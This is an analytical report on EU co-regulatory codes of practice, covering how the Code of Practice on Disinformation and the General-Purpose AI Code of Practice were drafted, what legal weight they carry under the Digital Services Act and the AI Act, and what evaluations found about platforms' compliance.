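# Codes of practice written with the firms that sign them: the EU codes on disinformation and general-purpose AI

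## What is a co-regulatory code, and what does a firm gain by signing one?

In co-regulation, a law sets duties and a code, which the regulated firms help to write, sets out how to meet them. It falls between self-regulation, in which firms write, adopt and monitor their own rules with no legal duty behind them, and ordinary legislation, in which a parliament or regulator writes rules that firms must follow. A firm can choose whether to sign a co-regulatory code, but the legal duty binds it either way. The European Union has two prominent codes of this kind for large technology firms.

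The EU Code of Practice on Disinformation ("the disinformation code") began in 2018 as self-regulation. Its signatories, the organisations that have signed all or part of it, rewrote it in 2022. On 1 July 2025 it became a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law on online platforms. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *Commission and EBDS endorse the integration of the Code of Practice* classes this form of the code as co-regulation. The code has 43 commitments (general promises) and 128 measures (specific steps under them), according to *The Code*, a page on its Transparency Centre website. They cover areas such as fake accounts, researchers' access to data, and advertising money that reaches sites spreading falsehoods. The Transparency Centre lists 42 signatories, including advertising bodies, fact-checkers and civil society groups as well as the big platforms.

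The European Commission, the EU's executive, published the newer code, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the AI code), on 10 July 2025. It spells out duties in the AI Act, the EU law on artificial intelligence. Those duties fall on providers, the companies that develop general-purpose AI models and place them on the EU market. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can perform many tasks and go into many products. The code's chapters on transparency and copyright are for every provider. A much longer chapter on safety and security is for providers whose models carry systemic risk, the law's term for a large-scale risk that triggers extra duties for the most capable models. Thirteen independent experts wrote the text after several rounds of comment from firms and others.

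### Signing under the Digital Services Act

The disinformation code gets its legal weight from a duty that the DSA imposes on very large platforms whether or not they sign the code. These are platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the Commission has designated under the DSA. Articles 34 and 35 require them to assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year and to reduce those risks with "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures. The risks include harm to elections and civic discourse, which disinformation can cause. But much disinformation is legal, and a code can supply detail that the articles leave out, such as how much fact-checking is enough or how strict an advertising policy should be.

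Codes are recognised under Article 45. The Commission and the European Board for Digital Services, on which national regulators sit, encourage firms to draw them up. When a significant risk concerns several very large platforms, the Commission may invite them to write a code with authorities and civil society. That code should contain performance indicators and a reporting scheme. A disinformation code already existed. Its signatories asked for recognition in October 2024, and the Commission and the Board each endorsed it on 13 February 2025.

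A recognised code is useful to a platform because Article 35(1)(h) of the DSA lists cooperation through codes of conduct among possible ways to reduce risk. The European Commission, in *Commission endorses the integration of the voluntary Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2025), called the code a "significant and meaningful benchmark" for compliance and wrote that full adherence "may be considered" an appropriate measure. But signatories choose their commitments one by one, so adherence is often only partial. Under Recital 104, participating in a code and implementing it "should not in itself presume compliance" with the DSA, so a platform could keep every promise in the code and still lose a case under Article 35. (Recitals are the numbered explanations at the front of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they create no duties of their own.)

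In return the platform accepts an audit. Under Article 37(1)(b), an independent auditor must check "any commitments undertaken" in a code of conduct, alongside the platform's legal duties, at least once a year and at the platform's expense. If the auditor finds fault, the platform has a month to respond to the recommendations and report back. The commitments became auditable on 1 July 2025, and EUbusiness reported that this date lets the checks run together with the wider DSA audits. *Soft Law, Hard Risks?* (2025), a policy brief from the think tank Interface, describes a gap in this system. The auditor checks only the commitments that the platform has signed, so a platform that drops a demanding commitment is no longer audited on it.

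Breaching the code does not itself carry a fine. If signatories systematically fail to comply, Article 45 provides only that the Commission and the Board "may invite" them to take the necessary action. Fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover apply to breaches of the DSA, and the code serves as evidence of whether a platform did enough.

If a platform refuses the Commission's invitation to take part in a code "without proper explanations", Recital 104 also allows the Commission to consider the refusal when deciding whether the platform has broken the law. On this wording, a platform that explains its refusal and shows equivalent measures should be safe. In *Codes of Conduct in the Digital Services Act*, however, the legal scholar Rachel Griffin (2024) argues that vague duties and annual audits make participation "all but inescapable" for the largest platforms. Griffin also points to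 Article 75, under which a platform that has already broken the DSA can offer to join a code as part of its remedy.

That describes the incentives well, but the pressure comes from a recital and from the Commission's discretion, so its strength depends on the Commission's readiness to bring a case. Interface noted that, as of November 2025, no such consequence had followed. These incentives also don't apply to the smaller signatories. A fact-checking organisation has no Article 35 duty to discharge and no DSA audit to pay for, so it must have other reasons to sign.

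### Signing under the AI Act

The AI code elaborates on the duties in Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act. Article 53 requires a provider to keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Under Article 55, providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate those models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

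Articles 53(4) and 55(2) let providers rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available. A harmonised standard is a technical specification that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows one enjoys a presumption of conformity, meaning the regulator must start by assuming that it complies. Following a code is an accepted way to argue compliance but creates no such presumption, and the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces the rules on models, can still reject that argument in a particular case. A provider that neither adheres to a code nor follows a standard must show "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess.

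Much of the gain is practical. The Commission has announced that it will place more trust in signatories and concentrate on whether they follow the code. Non-signatories have to report what they do instead, and they may receive more requests for information. The Commission makes a similar offer to signatories of a newer code on labelling AI-generated content, for whom enforcement "will focus on monitoring adherence to the code". Providers of models without systemic risk may sign for the Article 53 duties alone. The Commission has accepted other partial signatures too, but a firm loses the benefit for whatever it leaves out.

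Until July 2026, it was unclear what kind of approval a code needed before firms could rely on it. The original Article 56(6) contained two procedures. In one, the AI Office and the AI Board, a body of member state representatives, assessed whether the code was adequate. In the other, the Commission could approve the code and give it "general validity" across the Union through an implementing act, a binding measure that it adopts under the supervision of a committee of national representatives. Lawyers could not be sure whether an adequacy assessment was enough or what general validity meant. On one reading, general validity would have made the code the only accepted route to compliance, even for firms that had refused to sign.

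The Commission and the Board published favourable adequacy assessments on 1 August 2025. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an EU law amending the AI Act, then removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity through an implementing act. Under the amended Article 56, the Commission assesses the code, "taking utmost account" of the Board's opinion, and publishes its assessment. In Recital 41 of the amending law, the legislators wrote that a formal act of approval is not strictly necessary because codes have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". They left the word "approved" in Articles 53(4) and 55(2), but according to the same recital, providers should be able to rely on a code that has a positive assessment. (The recital cites Article 54(2) where it evidently means 55(2).) The change is welcome for a firm that dislikes the code, since the Commission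 can no longer give the code general validity over the firm's objection.

Article 56(9) contains a different threat. If the drafters had not finished the code by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office had found it inadequate, the Commission could have issued its own common rules for all providers by implementing act. The code was ready in time and passed its assessment, so the Commission has not used this power. It might be able to do so if the AI Office later finds that the code has become inadequate.

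The 2026 law also left Article 101, on fines, unchanged. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, whether or not the provider has signed a code. The Commission has had the power to set fines since August 2026. When it decides the amount, it must take into account any commitments the provider made in a code, and it has indicated that it may treat them as a mitigating factor.

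### One duty, with and without a signature

Article 53(1)(a), for example, requires a firm to keep its model's technical documentation up to date and to give it to the AI Office on request. Suppose firms A and B release comparable models and only A has signed the AI code.

The transparency chapter contains a model documentation form. Firm A, which has signed the code, fills it in, revises it when the model changes and sends it when the AI Office asks. The officials know the format, so they can check right away whether the entries are complete and true. Firm B, which has not signed, keeps the same kind of information in its own engineering records, which may well be fuller than the form. It first has to persuade the officials that these records are an adequate way to meet the duty. They will probably compare the records with the form, because the form belongs to a code that the Commission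 has already found adequate. If the officials accept the records, B has complied. The AI Act has no counterpart to the DSA's recital on unexplained refusal, so B's decision not to sign does not count against it.

If both firms left out the same required facts about training, both have broken Article 53 and face the same maximum fine. A can ask the Commission to give weight to its commitments when it sets the amount, but that request will be unconvincing if A didn't use the form it had promised to use. Signing has mostly given A predictability. In exchange, A has given up the chance to find a less laborious way to document its model, and it can now be held to a public promise.

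### The case for joint drafting and the case against

Legislators who bring firms into the drafting usually do so because the firms have knowledge they lack. The engineers who run a recommendation algorithm or train a language model know how hard it is to change and where it fails, and officials learn much of this from them. Another reason is speed. Griffin concedes that revising a code with many signatories is slow, but says it is much faster than the years of negotiation behind a law like the DSA. Waiting for judges to settle what a vague article means takes even longer. The EU's data protection law had been in force for five years before a series of rulings established that Meta lacked a valid legal basis for its targeted advertising.

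A code can also cover material that a legislature would hesitate to regulate, such as disinformation, which Interface gives as an example of content that is legal but harmful. A statute against false statements would conflict with freedom of expression, while a platform's promise to stop funding them through advertising raises less of a conflict. Firms may also comply more readily with a code. The criminologist John Braithwaite, who proposed "enforced self-regulation" in 1982, expected companies to be more committed to rules they had written themselves.

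Critics answer that the firms have an obvious conflict of interest. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries tend to acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, which is now called regulatory capture. Drafting meetings give large companies many chances to do this, since they can send specialists to every meeting and a small charity cannot. Griffin observes that even fairly open consultations tend to reproduce such differences in money and organisation.

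Without a code, Article 35 would leave each platform to decide which risks mattered and what to do about them, and Griffin worries that platforms would pick the convenient ones. Courts might not correct this, because judges often look to existing industry practice when interpreting a vague rule, a tendency that the sociologist Lauren Edelman calls "legal endogeneity". A code drafted with outsiders could therefore reduce the industry's influence over what the law comes to mean. But if the outsiders take part only for show, the code would increase that influence by giving the industry's habits official approval.

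Because signing is voluntary, there is also a limit to what a code's drafters can ask. A code that the main firms refuse to sign is of little use, so each of them can bargain by threatening not to sign, and the text tends to weaken towards what the least willing important firm will accept. How much it weakens depends on what a firm faces if it refuses. In 2018 no legal duty backed the disinformation code, so a platform faced no legal consequences for promising very little. A firm has reason to accept more if it would otherwise have to prove its compliance from scratch or follow rules that the Commission wrote alone.

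Codes also raise a question of accountability, because no parliament votes on them. Under the DSA, the Commission encourages the drafting, evaluates the result and enforces the law behind it, and Interface points out that no independent body reviews whether the procedure was fair or the content adequate. Griffin raises a concern separate from industry capture: in informal talks with platforms, unelected officials may obtain restrictions on speech that they could not have got through a legislature. In late 2025, Interface found too little evidence to say whether such codes change what platforms do or merely produce paperwork.

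### How the AI Act came to include a code

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, both chambers of the EU legislature tried to add some, though neither proposed codes of practice. The Council, which represents national governments, wanted the Commission to extend the requirements for high-risk AI systems to general-purpose systems through an implementing act. The European Parliament wanted the law itself to set specific duties for "foundation models".

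The idea seems to have come from France, Germany and Italy. In November 2023, near the end of the negotiations, the three governments circulated a non-paper, an informal statement of position, opposing "un-tested norms" for foundation models. They suggested "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for the time being, possibly followed by European standards. France and Germany each had a company developing such models, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany.

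In the December 2023 deal, Parliament got binding duties, now in Articles 53 and 55, while the three governments got a code that firms would help to write and could decline to sign. If the code failed, the Commission could set common rules. The final talks were private, so the link between the non-paper and Article 56 is an inference, but a fairly safe one because neither chamber's earlier position included codes.

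Timing was another reason to use a code. The duties were to apply from August 2025, and standards bodies often need years to write a standard. The negotiators had little time to work out the technical detail themselves, so they left it to a code due by 2 May 2025, nine months after the AI Act entered into force.

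## Who wrote the disinformation code?

Platforms and advertising bodies wrote the 2018 disinformation code by themselves. In 2021 and 2022, a larger group that included fact-checkers and campaigners rewrote it along lines the Commission had set out. The signatories hired the people who ran the rewrite.

### The 2018 text and its critics

The Commission called for a code in an April 2018 policy paper on online disinformation and convened a Multistakeholder Forum to produce one. The forum had two groups. The major platforms sat in the Working Group with their trade association, ad exchanges and advertisers' associations. The Sounding Board brought together media organisations, civil society, fact-checkers and academics. Only the Working Group drafted the code, though the Sounding Board could send comments and give an opinion at the end.

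*The Sounding Board's Unanimous Final Opinion on the So-Called Code of Practice* (2018), issued on 24 September, measured the text against the EU's own definition of self-regulation. The board found "no common approach, no clear and meaningful commitments, no measurable objectives", no way to monitor progress and no tool for compliance or enforcement. It concluded that the platforms had not delivered a code of practice. It asked the Commission to check whether the signatories carried out their stated intentions, suggested the 2019 European elections as a test case, and wanted an assessment in the first quarter of that year.

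The *EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* supports most of this. It has 21 numbered commitments. Fifteen cover advertising on disinformation sites, political advertising, fake accounts and bots, help for users, and help for researchers. The other six cover reporting and review.

The signatories shared a definition of disinformation, which they took from the Commission, but agreed on little else. They wrote that the code "allows for different approaches to accomplishing the spirit of the provisions", and each chose which commitments to accept. In Commitment 4 they promised "reasonable efforts" towards disclosing issue-based advertising, meaning paid messages about subjects such as immigration or climate change. They had not yet defined the term, and in Commitment 21 they promised only to "endeavour" to do so.

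The complaint about unclear commitments is fair, since many of them rest on verbs like "invest", "encourage" and "support". A platform that paid for one small feature showing users other points of view could claim to have honoured Commitment 9. In Commitment 2 the signatories promised only to keep following existing advertising rules. But a few commitments were firmer. Signatories agreed to publish their rules on automated accounts (Commitment 6) and not to prohibit or discourage good-faith research (Commitment 13), and an outsider could have told whether a platform had broken either of these.

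The board was right about measurable objectives. The code has a section on "Key Performance Indicators", but it begins with a promise to write an annual report that "may include" various details, and it contains no target or baseline. The board went too far on monitoring, at least on paper, because the signatories promised to publish those reports and to choose an objective third party to review them. For enforcement, the other signatories could invite an offender to withdraw once they had explored "all reasonable avenues". Any signatory could also leave the code, or drop a single commitment, at any time.

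The Working Group also included no restrictions on the targeting of political advertising in the code's 21 commitments, although this had been one of the Commission's aims for the code in April 2018.

The drafters wrote loosely partly because they thought their different business models required flexible indicators. A search engine can't report the same figures as an association of advertising agencies. The drafters were also wary of becoming judges of truth, and the code states that signatories should not delete lawful content solely because someone thinks it false.

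Outside critics disagreed about what was wrong. The consumer organisation BEUC, a member of the Sounding Board, reported in *Disinformation* (2018) that its director, Monique Goyens, thought platforms were badly placed to tackle a problem that earned them advertising money. ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for freedom of expression, also found the promises minimal and criticised the forum's division into two groups. But it was also worried that the Commission was pressing private firms to follow its implicit wishes in a process with no room for fundamental rights. On that view, a tougher code from the same process could have been worse.

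The opinion did not delay the code. The Commission published both on 26 September, and Facebook, Google, Twitter, Mozilla and five trade associations signed the code on 16 October. The Commission did act on something close to the board's last suggestion by monitoring the platforms in the months before the May 2019 European elections.

### What the reviewers found and what the Commission asked for

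Two years later the European Commission's own staff came to many of the same conclusions. Their *Assessment of the Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2020) drew on the signatories' first-year reports, a review by ERGA (the group of national audiovisual regulators), and a study the Commission had bought from the consultancy Valdani, Vicari and Associates (VVA). They credited the code with opening a regular dialogue and making the platforms' policies more visible. Before the 2019 elections the main platforms had for the first time labelled political advertisements in the EU and put them in public archives.

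The list of faults was longer. The signatories had never engaged the third-party reviewer, which the staff called a breach of the code. They reported many figures for the whole EU or the whole world, so a national regulator could not tell what a platform had done in its country. Only Facebook had defined issue-based advertising. Twitter had declined the commitments to help users judge the news and to rank authoritative content higher. No individual advertiser had signed the code. The staff also noted that the code did not promise users a way to appeal if a platform wrongly demoted a post or suspended an account, a gap that matters more as the rest of a code gets stricter.

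ERGA and VVA both wanted to keep the code and back it with law. ERGA recommended a "formal backstop mechanism" for monitoring and enforcement. VVA proposed sanctions and means of redress. It also proposed service-level indicators, which would show what each platform did and with what result, and structural indicators, which would show how much disinformation people in the EU were seeing overall, for example by following the news consumption of a sample of volunteers in each country.

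The Commission proposed the DSA in December 2020, and in May 2021 it published guidance on how the signatories should strengthen the code. The European Commission (2021) singled out advertising money as an area where the code had made too little progress, citing an estimate by the Global Disinformation Index, a group that rates news sites, that disinformation sites aimed at Europe earned about $76 million a year from advertising. The Commission wanted tighter rules on who could earn that money, a shared list of forbidden manipulation techniques, and wider access to data for researchers. It also wanted platforms to use fact-checkers' work consistently, in all EU countries and languages, and to pay fairly for it. It adopted both of VVA's types of indicator and asked for a common reporting template with national figures, a public website, a permanent task-force that it would chair, and reports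 every six months from the largest services.

The Commission wrote that signatories should not "in principle" opt out of commitments relevant to their services, and should publicly justify any opt-out. All of this was advice, and the Commission left the wording to the signatories, but it had already settled most of the subjects and much of the structure.

### The rewriting and its honest broker

The revision began in June 2021. The Commission invited new participants, and by early October eight had joined, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on disinformation* (2021). Among them were the video platform Vimeo, the campaign group Avaaz and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. By December there were 26. The Commission first expected the finished code by the end of 2021, then moved the date to the end of March 2022 so that the larger group could write commitments suited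 to its members' different services. The signatories presented the code on 16 June 2022, after the EU's legislators had agreed on the DSA.

Fact-checkers and civil society groups now helped draft the code, whereas in 2018 they could only comment on it. Some of the newcomers had a stake in its terms. Fact-checkers wanted platforms to pay them, and companies that rate websites or verify advertising stood to gain if signatories promised to use such services. Still, their interests differed from those of the platforms, a difference that had been missing from the drafting in 2018.

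VVA ran the process with Oreste Pollicino, a professor of constitutional law at Bocconi University in Milan, who had the title of "honest broker". The European Commission's press release *Disinformation* (2022) describes both as "contracted by the Signatories". VVA had earlier evaluated the first code for the Commission, so it knew that code's faults well. When it helped the signatories write the next one, the platforms were among its clients.

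Pollicino's position is less clear. The World Economic Forum's profile says the Commission appointed him, while the Commission's account mentions only the contract. Both could be true if the Commission chose him and the signatories paid. The profile also lists him as a member of the Sounding Board, which had rejected the 2018 text, so he was not an obvious choice for a platform looking for a friendly chairman. Costa's article for Bocconi, *A New Code of Discipline Against Online Disinformation*, says he started work as coordinator six months before the presentation. The revision was already half over by then. He describes himself in the article as a "facilitator and coordinator of the very complex process".

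A facilitator can decide much about how a negotiation runs, such as which disputes to take first and which compromise wording to propose, but cannot make a firm accept a promise. Under the 2018 code, all the signatories had to agree to any change, which on its face gave each existing signatory a veto over the revision. Even after they had agreed on a text, each could still decline parts of it. The Commission had no formal say in the wording either, though it could declare that the result failed to meet its guidance, or later refuse to recognise the code under the DSA. It eventually announced that the code as a whole met its expectations, while stating on its page listing the signatories that the text was their work and "not endorsed by the Commission".

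The participants' accounts are mostly favourable, with reservations. Maldita.es, a Spanish fact-checking organisation that negotiated for more than half a year, wrote in *The new ‘Strengthened European Code on Disinformation’* (2022) that nobody in such a process gets everything they want, but that the code could be a clear improvement if the platforms kept to it. DOT Europe (2022), the platforms' trade association, called the industry's promises "extensive and ambitious". Avaaz and several other new signatories were more guarded. In *EU Disinformation Code* (2022), they gave the platforms seven months, until the first reports were due, to prove that the code worked.

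These statements date from launch day or soon after and come from organisations that had just signed the text. EU DisinfoLab (2022), a research group that tracks disinformation, welcomed the result but wrote that the process could have involved outside experts better, a point that several civil society organisations had raised. Chystoforova and Reviglio (2025), in *Framing the role of experts in platform governance*, drew on 40 interviews to study how experts involved in the code saw it. They found mixed opinions about whether the code worked and widespread distrust of the platforms. They also identified "systemic resource asymmetries" as a limit on platform governance. An organisation benefits less from a place in the process if it cannot spare anyone to take part for six months.

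### The structure of the 2022 code

Thirty-four organisations signed at the launch. According to the lists in the European Commission's *Questions and Answers*, 24 were new and ten had signed the old code, including Google, Meta, Twitter, Microsoft and TikTok. The Commission counts 44 commitments on its policy page, one more than the Transparency Centre. The signatories do not seem to have deleted anything when the code became part of the DSA system, since only the preamble and some technical points changed.

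The code specifies what signatories must report under each measure. This includes "qualitative reporting elements", which are written descriptions of a policy or practice, and "service level indicators", which are figures, often for each EU country. Signatories had six months to put their promises into effect and one more month to file a first report. After that, the very large platforms were to report every six months and other signatories once a year. The signatories also promised to work towards structural indicators, with a first set due within nine months.

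A permanent task-force chaired by the Commission keeps the code up to date. Its members are the signatories, ERGA, the EU's diplomatic service and the European Digital Media Observatory, a network of researchers and fact-checkers. It meets at least twice a year and can review the commitments as technology and law change. In 2018 the signatories had reserved such reviews for their own meetings and promised only to invite the Commission.

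Each signatory still chooses its own commitments. It fills in a subscription document listing the commitments and measures it accepts and the services they cover. In the preamble, as amended for the DSA, signatories agree to accept whatever is "relevant and pertinent" to their services and to explain why anything they leave out is not. In 2018, they did not have to explain omissions. But each signatory still makes the first judgement of relevance itself, and smaller services may replace the listed measures with lighter ones of their own. A signatory can also drop a commitment it finds no longer "relevant, pertinent and practicable" after discussing the change with the task-force and giving its reasons. The task-force has no stated power to refuse. Several large platforms later used this freedom to cut their commitments.

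### One promise before and after

Commitment 1 concerns the advertising money that reaches disinformation sites, and it changed a great deal between the two versions. In 2018 the signatories promised to "deploy policies and processes to disrupt advertising and monetization incentives for relevant behaviours". They gave the example of a site misrepresenting itself or its purpose. The policies "may, as appropriate" include tools that help advertisers avoid certain sites, and the annual report "may include" an account of what the platform had done.

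A platform could keep placing the advertisements that fund a website publishing invented stories about vaccines, and still claim to have kept the 2018 promise, as long as the site did not pretend to be something else. The Commission's staff found in 2020 that platforms had concentrated only on "imposter websites" that hide their identity, and that it was unclear whether they had done anything effective about the others.

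In 2022 the signatories promised to "defund the dissemination of disinformation" and listed six measures for doing so. Under Measure 1.1, a company that sells advertising must publish and enforce a policy against placing advertisements next to disinformation or on sources that repeatedly break its rules. Under Measure 1.2, it must tighten the conditions for earning advertising revenue through its services. For both measures, the Transparency Centre's text of the code requires the company to report how many times it acted under each policy, by country or language, and how many accounts or web domains it barred from earning money. Regulators can use these figures to question a platform about differences in enforcement between countries.

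The new promise covers the vaccine site, provided the platform's policy treats the site's stories as harmful disinformation. The platform writes that policy, and the figures show only how often it enforced the policy, so a platform with a narrow policy can truthfully report a small number.

A better measure is how much advertising still reaches disinformation sites after the platforms have acted. In 2020 VVA proposed measuring the total advertising revenue of the 100 most prominent sites, and the Commission's guidance suggested counting the advertisements that appeared on such sites. The 2022 signatories adopted neither method. They agreed to set up a working group that would recommend one within six months, allowing for "legal constraints" and "methodological challenges". Those difficulties are real, because no single company sees all the money and someone has to decide which sites to include,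 but this figure could also have embarrassed the platforms more than any other.

Most of the pressure for the change seems to have come from the DSA. In June 2022 the commissioner Thierry Breton warned that very large platforms that repeatedly broke the code and failed to reduce risks properly could be fined under the DSA. Maldita.es saw the law's effect in which commitments companies accepted. Google, Meta, Twitter, TikTok and Microsoft accepted many of the most important ones, while many platforms below the DSA's size threshold, including Twitch, accepted little, and Telegram did not sign the code. Smaller companies also have fewer staff to write reports, so the law can't explain the whole difference.

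The new participants probably mattered too, but their influence is harder to separate from the Commission's. Fact-checkers took part in the drafting and obtained a chapter of commitments, including fair payment for their work. But the Commission had already asked for nearly all of that in its guidance, before any of them joined the drafting.

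## Did the platforms do what they had signed?

Outside reviewers have mostly found that the large platforms complied only partly with the 2022 code and that many of their claims were impossible to verify. One of the main evaluations, *Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* (Botan and Meyer, 2025), assessed Meta, Google, Microsoft and TikTok on their reports for January to June 2024. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), the EU-funded network that sits on the code's task-force, published it in June 2025.

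The platforms' grades covered eight commitments, all about support for users, researchers and fact-checkers. The chapters on advertising money, political advertising and fake accounts were left out, so a platform's record on defunding disinformation sites did not affect its grades.

Two reviewers read each service's report and filled in a grid of mostly yes-or-no questions, such as whether the platform had listed its fact-checking partners in a given country or counted the posts it had labelled. They checked claims against outside sources where they could. Botan and Meyer therefore used "compliance" to mean how complete and verifiable a company's reporting was, which is not quite the same as whether it kept its promises.

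| Commitment | Meta | Microsoft | Google | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media literacy (17) | Partial | Low | Partial | High |
| Tools to identify disinformation (21) | Partial | Low | Partial | Partial |
| Researchers' access to non-personal data (26) | Partial | Low | Partial | High |
| Governance of access to sensitive data (27) | Low | Low | Low | Partial |
| Cooperation with researchers (28) | Partial | Low | Partial | Partial |
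| Cooperation with fact-checkers (30) | Partial | Low | High | Partial |
| Use of fact-checks in services (31) | Partial | Low | High | Partial |
| Fact-checkers' access to information (32) | Low | Low | Low | Partial |

Only four of the 32 grades are High, and one of those is doubtful. Botan and Meyer gave TikTok High for media literacy in their summary but Partial in the detailed chapter, where they complained of minimal engagement data. Microsoft scored Low throughout, though Botan and Meyer advised readers to consider this alongside the particular risks of Bing and LinkedIn.

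EDMO surveyed 91 experts from 25 countries between December 2024 and February 2025 to judge how effective the platforms' efforts were. The experts rated Google's efforts good for users, researchers and fact-checkers. Meta's ratings were excellent for researchers, good for fact-checkers and mixed for users. TikTok's were fair for users, poor for researchers and very poor for fact-checkers, and Microsoft's were poor or very poor for all three groups.

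Some of these ratings rest on very few people. Only four fact-checkers in the survey had an agreement with TikTok, and Microsoft was rated "very poor" for data access because no respondent named any Microsoft tool for researchers. Still, the survey revealed a problem that didn't show up in the grid. TikTok earned a High for data access because it had documented its research API, a channel through which software can request data, and had published the number of applications by country. But a researcher who had used the API said its data was poor and didn't match data collected directly from the site.

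*Accountability in name only* (Botan, 2026), a peer-reviewed article, drew on the 41 fact-checkers in the same survey and on platform reports up to early 2025. This time Google got only Partial for Commitments 30 and 31, although the notes beside the grades had hardly changed, so the difference between Partial and High is evidently small. Botan concluded that the platforms' cooperation was "more performative than substantive", mainly because fact-checkers rarely learned whether their work had led to a label or a change in ranking. That seems too harsh on Meta, whose programme the fact-checkers generally rated good or fair. One called it outstanding among the platforms but complained that yearly contracts made it hard to keep a team together.

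EDMO's national hubs, whose researchers helped with the evaluation, also monitor the code in their own countries. Moreno Castro, Paisana and colleagues, in *Annual report on monitoring activities of the Code of Practice of Disinformation*, followed the media literacy commitment in Spain and Portugal, using the platforms' reports from 2024 and 2025 and the EDMO survey. DE FACTO, the French hub, covered September 2024 to June 2025 in its *Annual report on compliance with the Code of Practice against Disinformation*. National monitoring can reveal that a programme that looks complete at EU level is absent in a particular country. Botan and Meyer named Greece, Hungary and Ireland as countries where some platforms had no agreements with fact-checkers.

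### The first reports

The most detailed count of gaps is in *But did they really?* (Mündges and Park, 2024), a peer-reviewed study of the first reports under the 2022 code, from early 2023. It covers all 859 pages. Two coders scored each measure from 1 (poor) to 3 (good), and the lead authors settled disagreements. Google averaged 2.1, Meta and TikTok 2.0, and Microsoft 1.9. Twitter, which left the code a few months later, got the lowest possible score.

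Excluding Twitter, 58% of the measures that required figures lacked at least some of them, and 49% of those that required a written account had gaps. The chapter on researchers had the lowest average score, 1.6. Political advertising had the highest, 2.2, but three of the five companies had opted out of most of that chapter because they banned political advertisements. Mündges and Park did not test whether the three companies enforced their bans, but noted earlier research that had found TikTok's enforcement insufficient.

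Some gaps could be expected the first time companies filled in a new template, but EDMO found similar ones, including missing national figures and little evidence of effects, in reports covering a period more than a year later. The two teams used different scales, so we can't tell from their scores whether reporting improved.

### The fact-checkers' verdict

The European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN), an association of more than 60 organisations, reviews only the promises about fact-checking. It compares what the platforms report publicly with its members' experience of working with them. EFCSN's *The Moment of Truth for the Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025) covers the reports for July to December 2024.

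EFCSN has an interest in whether platforms comply. It is a signatory and chairs the task-force's subgroup on fact-checking, and its members can gain money because the commitments it assesses include what it lists as "fair financial contributions" to fact-checkers. Its members are also best placed to know whether a partnership that a platform reports actually exists.

According to their evidence, YouTube claimed in an earlier report to have agreements with "EU-based fact-checking organisations", but these worked in countries such as Myanmar, Brazil and Indonesia. Microsoft cited one agreement with the news agency AFP 41 times to show coverage across Europe, but it amounted to a subscription to AFP's fact-checking wire. After the network objected, Microsoft named no partner for Bing in its next report. LinkedIn relied on a single organisation, Reuters, for 21 languages.

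The network rated Meta's programme "best-in-class in many respects". Meta listed 29 partners covering every EU country except Malta. It let them choose most of what they checked, but exempted politicians. TikTok also had a working programme, but used the results mainly in its moderation process, where users seldom saw them.

EDMO's grade for Google is the hardest to reconcile with the fact-checkers' account. EDMO gave Google High for using fact-checks in its services, citing panels on both Search and YouTube, whereas the fact-checkers wrote that YouTube had made no effort to integrate their work. Part of the disagreement arises because EDMO gave the two services a single grade. Search displayed fact-checks, with more than 120 million impressions in the EU every six months by Google's count, until the company announced in June 2025 that it would retire the feature. For YouTube, EDMO's reviewers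 relied largely on Google's description.

The platforms explained some of the gaps in their reports. Google and YouTube wrote "not subscribed" under the fact-checking chapter, which they had dropped in January 2025, and called its commitments "not relevant, practicable or appropriate for its services". But they had been subscribed to most of the chapter during the six months the reports covered. Microsoft argued that Bing does not "host user content" and that the chapter was out of proportion to LinkedIn's risks. The fact-checkers replied that the code's preamble mentions relevance but not proportionality. They are right about the preamble, but Article 35 of the DSA requires proportionate measures, so Microsoft's argument about LinkedIn should be judged on the facts.

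### Reading a reporting entry

For the second half of 2024, Facebook reported that it had used 150,000 fact-checking articles to label more than 27 million pieces of content in the EU. It also reported that users abandoned 47% of attempted shares after seeing a fact-checking warning. This is one of the better entries in the reports because it includes data on users' behavior.

Even so, it is hard to tell from these figures how well Facebook kept its promise. Meta did the counting itself. Nobody outside the company knows how many false posts were on Facebook, so the 27 million labels could have covered most of them or a small fraction. Software copies each label onto matching posts, so one popular hoax can add thousands to the total. If the number rises in the next report, Facebook may have become better at finding false posts, or there may have been more of them. The figure also leaves out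 how many people saw a post before the label appeared.

EFCSN took the 47% as proof that the labels work. They may well, but the entry alone can't establish how much of the figure is due to them, because some users will abandon a share whenever a box interrupts them and others would have changed their minds anyway. To find out, Meta would have to compare these users with a similar group who saw no warning.

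A national regulator would also need figures for its own country. The totals above are for the whole EU, and Botan and Meyer found little or no country-level data from Meta on the scale of its fact-checking interventions in the preceding half-year.

Other entries are even harder to use. In its first report, LinkedIn said fact-checkers had reviewed 252 items. The number fell to 146 in a later report and to 106 for the second half of 2024, which could reflect less disinformation or less checking. In early 2023 TikTok estimated that fake accounts made up 0.0067% of its monthly active users, while Meta's estimate for its own platforms was around 5%. Mündges and Park considered TikTok's figure implausibly low. Microsoft supplied figures for only four of twelve manipulation techniques and said it could not compute the rest, although other companies had computed some of them.

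Many of the written answers describe what the platforms did but not what effect it had. In 2023, Meta wrote of its labels that "we know this program is working" but offered little evidence. Asked about tools for media literacy and critical thinking, Instagram described a campaign that taught young people about privacy settings and screen time.

### Reports and audits under the DSA

In March 2026, the signatories published their first reports since the code became part of the DSA system, covering July to December 2025. The companies still write these reports themselves. The European Commission's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2026) describes the reports' chapters on the war in Ukraine and on elections, and their data on the platforms' policies, but does not assess how well the platforms complied.

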